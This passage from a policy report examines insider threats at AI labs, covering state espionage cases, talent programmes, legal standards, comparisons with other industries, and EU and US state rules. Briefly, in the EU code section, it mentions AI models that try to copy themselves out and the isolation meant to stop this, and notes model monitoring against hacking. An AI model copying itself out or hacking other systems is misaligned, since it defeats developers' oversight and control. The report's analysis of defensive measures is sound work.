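For the price of a trip and a speaker's fee, China might have gained years of engineering work. Instead, the operation exposed Xu as an intelligence officer and gave American prosecutors a rare view of how he worked. Xu wrongly believed that he controlled the engineer. That mistake is the main risk of recruiting someone already inside a company, and it explains why a state may prefer to let people volunteer.

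AI researchers often get invitations to speak abroad, and nearly all are genuine. A lab that banned such trips would lose a lot of useful contact with other scientists. Labs would probably do better to ask staff to report who is paying for the trip and any questions the host asks about internal work.

### Talent programmes

China runs many programmes that offer scientists and engineers abroad money, research funds or housing to bring their skills to China. The best known, Thousand Talents, began in 2008. A US Senate subcommittee's *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise* (2019) counted about 200 such programmes and reported that Thousand Talents had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017. China has since stopped promoting it by name, but similar programmes continue.

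A state can obtain stolen technology without ordering a theft. Someone who applies for Chinese government support describes what she could build in China, and officials decide whether to support it. If her best proposal depends on technology that belongs to her employer, she has an incentive to take it. The state can choose among proposals, spends nothing on the ones it rejects, and can truthfully say that it never asked for stolen technology.

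Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, took trade secrets about the coatings inside drink cans. She planned to produce the coatings with a Chinese company and applied to Thousand Talents around the same time. A jury convicted her of economic espionage and trade secret theft in 2021. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2023 but ordered a new sentence.

You's case is a poor guide to the programmes' ordinary participants. Many countries try to attract scientists from abroad, and joining a programme is usually legal if the scientist tells her employer and brings only her own knowledge. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many participants steal anything. The programmes clearly give people an incentive to bring technology to China, but an AI researcher's application to one is weak evidence that she intends to steal.

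They also complicate the statistics on who starts a theft. If an employee copies files and then applies for a grant, an analyst would normally classify the theft as self-initiated, because nobody approached the employee. The finding that most insiders act on their own initiative therefore doesn't rule out state influence on many of them.

### Why a state's role is hard to prove

US law treats the theft of a trade secret differently depending on who the thief expects to benefit. Ordinary trade secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, but prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

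An engineer might steal a training method to start a company in Shanghai, write private messages only about getting rich, and later receive a grant from the city government. The theft would be easy to prove, but the grant wouldn't show whether she intended to help the government when she copied the files. Governments gain tax and jobs from almost any successful company, so if that benefit were enough, nearly every theft for a foreign start-up would count as economic espionage. In Linwei Ding's case, the judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence that he intended to help China's government came too late.

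If the engineer took the method to a company that the government substantially owns or controls, helping the company would count as helping the government, provided she knew about the connection. But ownership is often unclear. A start-up may have private founders, a city-backed investor and a large state customer, and an engineer who joins it may know little about any of them.

Prosecutors can also charge someone with acting in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the Attorney General, as they did with Abouammo. This charge doesn't have to involve a trade secret, so it can cover an employee who hands over users' phone numbers. But prosecutors must prove that the person agreed to act for the government, and someone who steals in the hope of a reward may never have spoken to an official.

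The legal record therefore covers some methods better than others. Recruitment can leave messages, meetings and payments as evidence, and in Xu's case prosecutors had the intelligence officer himself in custody. A placed agent may leave no such evidence after she joins the company, because she got her instructions years earlier. Reward programmes produce many public documents, but these seldom include an order to steal. A low number of convictions for economic espionage can't show that states are seldom involved, though stolen technology can also end up in China without the government having directed the theft.

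### Have states already infiltrated AI labs?

Several people close to the industry think foreign spies are in the labs or soon will be. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that, without much better security, American labs would leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. His main evidence was the weak security he said he had seen at the labs. That period ended in June 2026, and no public evidence shows whether he was right. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was sure that people were trying to steal the labs' algorithmic secrets. He said they might be succeeding but didn't describe a case.

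*AI Security Priorities*, which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, says labs face state threats that no company can handle alone. It recommends that governments share classified intelligence with labs and help develop ways to vet staff who have sensitive access. The paper discloses that several contributors work for companies that could profit from its advice, though RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Its assessment, like RAND's finding that human intelligence attacks are highly feasible, is expert judgement about a threat and doesn't identify a spy at any lab.

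Whether the warning is right depends a lot on what "infiltrated" means. Suppose that leading labs employ 10,000 people in total and that one in 5,000 is working for a foreign state. If each person's chance is independent, the chance of at least one such insider is:

1 − 0.9998^10,000 ≈ 86%

At a rate of one in 100,000, the probability falls to about 10%. Both rates are invented, and no public evidence shows which is closer to the truth. Even if a lab does employ an agent, that person might be a junior accountant with no access to research. At least one lab has quite likely employed someone with secret ties to a state, but the public evidence is weak for the much more serious claim that a state regularly receives the labs' best research through insiders.

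It is still reasonable to expect states to try to place or recruit insiders at AI developers. States have recruited or tried to recruit insiders at companies whose secrets were worth less than a leading AI model, and North Korean workers are already applying to AI companies. Governments may also know of cases they haven't disclosed, but outsiders can't tell how strong any undisclosed evidence is.

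### The objection to suspicion by nationality

States often approach people who speak their language or whom they have some hold over, as in the Twitter and GE cases. But a person's country of origin is a better guide to whether a state will contact them than to whether they will agree, which weakens the case for watching or excluding staff from countries such as China. GE's engineer came from the country that approached him, and he helped the FBI catch its officer.

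A nationality rule would also miss many of the people it was meant to catch. Abouammo was an American citizen, and about two-thirds of the recent spies in Herbig's study had been American citizens since birth. North Korea's workers often apply with stolen American identities, so a lab that relaxed its checks for Americans would make it easier for them to get hired. Carefully verifying identity works better, and the lab can do it for every applicant.

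The US government's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, shows the harm of getting this wrong. The Justice Department set it up to fight economic espionage, but a 2021 MIT Technology Review investigation found that only about a quarter of its cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade secret theft. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Several cases against academics collapsed, including one against MIT professor Gang Chen.

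*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61% had considered leaving the United States. Many may never leave, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. Still, even a small rise in departures could hurt AI labs. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Some of those who leave would take their knowledge to China, which the policy was meant to prevent.

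Suspicion of foreign staff can also help a hostile state, because a researcher who already feels mistrusted is less likely to tell her lab that police in her home country have visited her parents. The lab could promise that reporting a threat won't count against her, though it might still have to limit her access for a while.

Basing checks on a person's access avoids much of this problem. A lab could vet everyone who can copy its weights or read its most valuable methods, regardless of nationality, without vetting most other staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel only in the two highest of their security levels, and labs may need government help to carry out these measures. Vetting can still be unfair if it counts relatives abroad against people, so a lab would need to ask whether someone has actually come under pressure,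 not only where their family lives.

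## How does insider risk at AI labs differ from that in other industries?

AI labs hold secrets that foreign states want, but they vet their staff much as other technology companies do. Makers of advanced chips are in almost the same position. Banks, drug companies and defence contractors share some of the labs' problems, but the law usually requires them to watch certain staff more closely. Secrets stolen from these industries are also often harder to use, because the thief may still need a factory, a regulator's approval or fast connections to a stock exchange.

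### Trading code at Goldman Sachs

On his last day at Goldman Sachs in June 2009, the programmer Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the bank's high-frequency trading code to a server in Germany. He was leaving for a start-up that had offered him over $1 million a year, more than twice his Goldman salary. The FBI arrested him less than a month later. He said he had meant to take only open-source files.

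That much code takes up only about 20 megabytes, so it is far easier to copy than a weight file. The code was less useful alone than model weights would be, because a trading firm also needs live market data, capital and very fast links to the exchanges. The likely buyers were rival trading firms, and a foreign government would have had little use for it.

A jury convicted Aleynikov, but a federal appeals court threw out the verdict in 2012. It held that the code wasn't a physical good, and that the trade secret law of the time didn't cover a system Goldman had built only for its own use. Congress changed the law within months. Under the old wording, someone who stole a model that a lab used only internally might have escaped conviction on the same grounds.

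Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, requires US brokerage firms to supervise everyone in their securities business and to review emails and other messages. The rule is meant to protect customers and markets rather than trading code, but a firm that already keeps and reviews messages can start investigating sooner when code goes missing. No comparable rule requires AI labs to monitor their staff this closely, though they can choose to.

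Financial firms also have more reason to worry about fraud. In *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (2012), most fraud cases came from banking and finance, while information technology had the most thefts of intellectual property. These figures are old, and they are case counts rather than rates, so they don't show which industry has the most honest staff.

### A stolen drug still needs trials

Yu Xue, a scientist at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in Pennsylvania, sent confidential documents about GSK's experimental antibody drugs to her co-founders at a company in Nanjing. She pleaded guilty in 2018.

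An insider can email research documents out of a drug company as easily as out of an AI lab, but the drug company's documents take much longer to make money from. Someone who steals the recipe for an antibody has to manufacture it, test it on patients for several years and persuade regulators to approve it. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Even an approved copy may infringe the original company's patents.

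Suppose that a stolen drug would earn $1 billion if approved, has a one in ten chance of approval and costs $80 million to test. The thief's expected profit is:

0.1 × $1 billion − $80 million = $20 million

The thief might wait eight years for it. Someone with a stolen model could rent computers and be using it within days.

Courts have trouble valuing thefts of this kind. The judge who sentenced Xue found that prosecutors hadn't proven she and her partners intended any loss to GSK, and an appeals court upheld that finding in 2022.

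US rules on drug company insiders mostly concern the drugs themselves. The Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, expects manufacturers to ask job applicants about past convictions before giving them access to controlled substances such as opioids. It has no similar policy for scientists who can read unpublished research.

### Fifty terabytes from a defence contractor

Harold Martin worked for a series of US defence contractors, most recently Booz Allen Hamilton, and held a top secret clearance. Over about two decades he took home classified material from the National Security Agency and other agencies. When the FBI searched his property in 2016, it seized about 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified. Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 and received a nine-year prison sentence, although prosecutors never showed that he had given any of the material to anyone.

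Size alone doesn't stop a patient insider from stealing a two-terabyte weight file, since fifty terabytes would hold 25 copies of it. But Martin could take his material gradually because each document was useful by itself. Part of a weight file is worth much less than the whole, and a thief who took years to copy the whole file would end up with an obsolete model.

American companies that handle classified information must run insider threat programmes. NRC's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees* traces this duty to a presidential order of October 2011. The duty has been part of a federal rule, 32 CFR Part 117, since February 2021. According to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a contractor must appoint a senior official to run the programme, train cleared employees and put controls on classified systems. It must also be able to combine relevant information from across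 the company. This helps because the personnel department may know about a grievance while the IT department knows about unusual downloads.

eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* requires contractors and their cleared staff to report events that could affect someone's clearance or indicate an insider threat. eCFR's *§ 2004.24 Insider threat program* requires government agencies to check that insider threat programmes exist.

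Martin's case is weak evidence against these rules, because the requirements for contractors took effect in May 2016, about three months before his arrest. It is better evidence against relying on clearances alone, since he kept his clearance for years while taking material home.

An AI lab with a classified contract has to follow the rules for classified work, but those rules don't cover its commercial models or its unpublished training methods. If they applied to the whole lab, it would have to keep many of its best researchers away from its most important research, because clearances normally go only to American citizens.

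### Chip secrets at TSMC

The closest comparison with AI labs is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's most advanced chips. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had moved to the marketing division of the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking equipment. Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC for confidential information, including secrets about the etching equipment for TSMC's new 2-nanometre chips. According to Courthouse News, Chen photographed and copied the material and passed it on.

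In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three TSMC employees to between two and six years, according to Taipei Times (2026). The court also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) but suspended the fine for three years. The defendants could appeal.

Chen's sentence was more than ten times as long as the one Linwei Ding received for stealing Google's AI secrets. One reason is that Taiwan's National Security Act gives special protection to "national core key technologies". American prosecutors have no such category for AI methods, so they usually rely on ordinary trade secret law unless they can prove intent to help a foreign government.

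Companies with ties to China have regularly targeted Taiwan's chipmakers, according to Fortune (2025), but in this case the information went to a supplier that was from a friendly country and wanted to sell TSMC more machines. A supplier that already made etching equipment could use the information immediately to improve its offer, while a rival chipmaker would have needed a factory costing tens of billions of dollars to use TSMC's methods. An AI lab's suppliers could also profit from inside information. For example, a cloud company negotiating a contract with a lab could benefit from knowing how many chips the lab's next model will need.

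ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, has responded to similar threats by setting up an intelligence post in Taiwan and an "Intelligence Fusion Centre", according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted* (2026).

Ordinary technology companies have also tightened their controls. Mint reports that Google restricts where employees' badges work and makes engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms where outside phones and computers aren't allowed. Apple limits who can see sensitive information, but it has still accused a former engineer of stealing Apple Watch secrets for a Chinese competitor. The law doesn't require most of these measures, but they help a company show in court that its information counts as a trade secret.

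### The industries side by side

| Industry | Worth stealing | How portable | Usable alone? | Who wants it | Vetting and monitoring | US law on insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Trading code, customer data | Very | Partly; needs capital and market links | Rivals, criminals | Messages reviewed | Duty to supervise securities staff |
| Drug makers | Research data, recipes | Very, except cell lines and other materials | Rarely; needs trials and approval | Rivals, start-ups, states | Varies; stricter around controlled drugs | Mainly protects the drugs |
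| Defence contractors | Classified plans and documents | Documents easily, hardware less so | Often, for a state | States | Government clearance and monitoring | Insider threat programme required |
| Chip makers | Production methods, designs | Very | Rarely, unless the thief already makes chips or equipment | States, rivals, suppliers | Strict at leading firms, but private | Mostly ordinary trade secret law |
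| Ordinary technology | Source code, product plans | Very | Partly; needs engineers | Rivals, start-ups | Varies | Mostly ordinary trade secret law |
| AI labs | Weights, methods, user data | Ideas very; weights are large but copyable | Weights yes, with enough computers; methods need a team | States, rivals, criminals | Private checks; growing security teams | State laws on protecting weights |

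The table describes typical secrets, and each industry has exceptions. For instance, a blackmailer could immediately use a drug company's list of trial patients.

### How unusual are AI labs really?

AI labs differ most clearly from other companies in having model weights to protect. Few industries keep a finished product worth billions in a single file that works as soon as someone copies it. Someone who steals a chip design still has to manufacture the chip. Film studios are a closer comparison because a stolen film needs no further work, but a film can't help the thief do research or write software. This difference is mostly theoretical so far, because nobody has publicly confirmed that an insider stole a lab's guarded weights.

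All these industries have valuable ideas that are simple enough to pass on in conversation. A trader can explain a strategy over lunch, and a chip engineer can remember the temperature at which a process works. AI labs may be more exposed because a good team elsewhere can test such an idea within days, while a drug company might need years. The evidence for this is still mostly expert judgement.

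Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that the leading AI companies have quickly added thousands of employees. If a company doubles its staff in a year and nobody leaves, half of its employees are in their first year, and their managers may not know them well enough to notice a change in behaviour. But the known cases don't show that new recruits are the main danger. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before his first upload, and Abdulrahman Alfozan had been at OpenAI for more than a year before the alleged recordings.

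It is well documented that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ many foreign nationals, but so do chip designers, drug companies and universities. This does distinguish AI labs from defence contractors, whose cleared staff are nearly all citizens. However, citizens can also be insider threats, as when Harold Martin, an American contractor, took classified NSA material home.

Evidence of an open culture comes mainly from insiders' accounts. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one shared repository (NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*). OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights.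 Both accounts can be true, and a rival could learn a lot from ordinary research code.

The shared repository was large and confusing, which may have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. An open codebase is therefore a bigger risk than it was a few years ago, even if the same people have access to it.

AI research inherited its openness from universities, but many Silicon Valley companies have a similar tradition. AI labs are more unusual in staying open while holding secrets that states want. Competition is one reason. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had heard of researchers taking their laptops to Starbucks to work. Gladstone had also heard of a security official who ruled out Chinese theft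 because no Chinese model had matched the lab's results. However, a state that stole a model would have good reason to hide it.

Some of this has changed since 2024. NDTV reports that in August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on improving security. OpenAI also trains staff to wipe whiteboards and not to wear its logo outside the office. Mint describes one training scenario in which a spy brings a child to a playground to befriend an employee who is there with their own child. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings about outsiders.

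Many AI researchers hold strong beliefs about the dangers of their work, and a few have given up money because of them. However, none of the known thefts at AI companies has a proven ideological motive. Defence contractors have had clearer cases of ideologically motivated theft, including that of Edward Snowden, who worked for Booz Allen Hamilton.

### State adversaries without state vetting

The chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company, says that states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Strider has a commercial interest in saying so, but the chip industry's experience supports the claim.

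AI labs have begun to build security teams something like those of defence contractors. According to figures from the research company Revelio Labs in Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), Anthropic's advertisements for insider-threat jobs rose from 14 in 2025 to 33 in 2026, and OpenAI's rose from 9 to 22. These increases probably overstate how much better protected the companies are, because not every advertisement leads to a hire and both companies have grown.

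An AI lab can check an applicant's references, criminal record and published work, but it can't search classified files for contacts with foreign intelligence, as a government can when it vets someone for a security clearance. OpenAI wants its new senior investigator to have a US government clearance, Huxiu reports, but the engineers that person might investigate usually don't need one.

Some checks are also illegal for most private employers. Huxiu reports that security specialists recommend examining employees' finances and social lives and giving them lie detector tests. A 1988 US law bans most private companies from using lie detectors on staff. Exceptions include investigations of a specific theft and some jobs involving controlled drugs. A drug maker may therefore be able to test a warehouse worker who handles opioids, while an AI lab can't routinely test an engineer who handles weights.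 Labs probably lose little by this, because lie detectors are unreliable and would wrongly cast suspicion on honest staff.

Chip makers face much the same problem as AI labs, as do biotech companies whose research interests a foreign government. Foreign states target them, but their own governments do not vet their staff. AI labs, however, have had much less time to prepare than ASML or TSMC.

### What the EU code requires

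The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on insiders at AI companies. The European Commission says the code's security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing the code is optional, and companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

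The definition of insider threats in that chapter, from the European Commission (2025), covers senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated a company. It also includes accidental leaks of a model and AI models that try to copy themselves elsewhere, so the code treats misaligned models as insiders, as Pistillo and colleagues later recommended for the US government. Companies that sign the code commit to:

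- background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, who might reasonably gain that ability, or who can reach the systems that control it
- limits on how many people can reach the weights without going through a specially protected interface
- a review of who has access at least every six months
- training for staff on how to recognise and report insider threats
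- periodic tests of employees' integrity
- isolation of models so that they can't copy themselves out, and checks for tampering in training data

The code doesn't specify how thorough a background check must be. A quick search of criminal records might satisfy the wording but would probably miss a placed agent with a clean history. A check at hiring also can't detect an employee who is recruited as an agent a year later, so the access limits and integrity tests matter more.

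The access rules protect weights much better than algorithmic insights. A researcher who knows a valuable training method but can't reach the weights or the systems that control access to them may not need a background check. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces another exemption, for any model less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense for public safety because stealing such a model adds little danger, but the developer could still lose a valuable secret.

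### What US state laws require

American state laws are much less specific. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law leaves background checks, monitoring and access limits to the developer.

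It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If an engineer sold a model to a foreign government that used it quietly, the lab would probably not have to report the sale, and the public record of thefts would stay empty.

California bars large developers from making materially false statements about following their own frameworks. This gives a lab's promises about insiders some legal force, but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

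Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. From January 2028, large developers must publish a framework that covers the protection of model weights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Independent audits start at the same time, according to Latham & Watkins, and must examine a company's internal controls and governance (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An auditor could discover that a lab doesn't follow its own access rules, which outsiders can't easily learn from a published framework.

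Illinois also bans retaliation against employees who report violations in good faith, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. A lab's insider threat team therefore has to be careful about whom it investigates, since an employee collecting evidence for a regulator may look much like one collecting files for a rival.

The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 adds little about staff. The internal controls listed in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) are for monitoring models, for example to stop them from hacking other systems.

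New York may end up with the strictest rules. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, repeats California's wording on "internal or external parties" (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). But it also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, and the department may try to take the lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The department already requires the banks and insurers it regulates to monitor what authorised users do with confidential data. If it applied the same approach to model weights, AI labs would have to monitor their own staff much as financial firms do.
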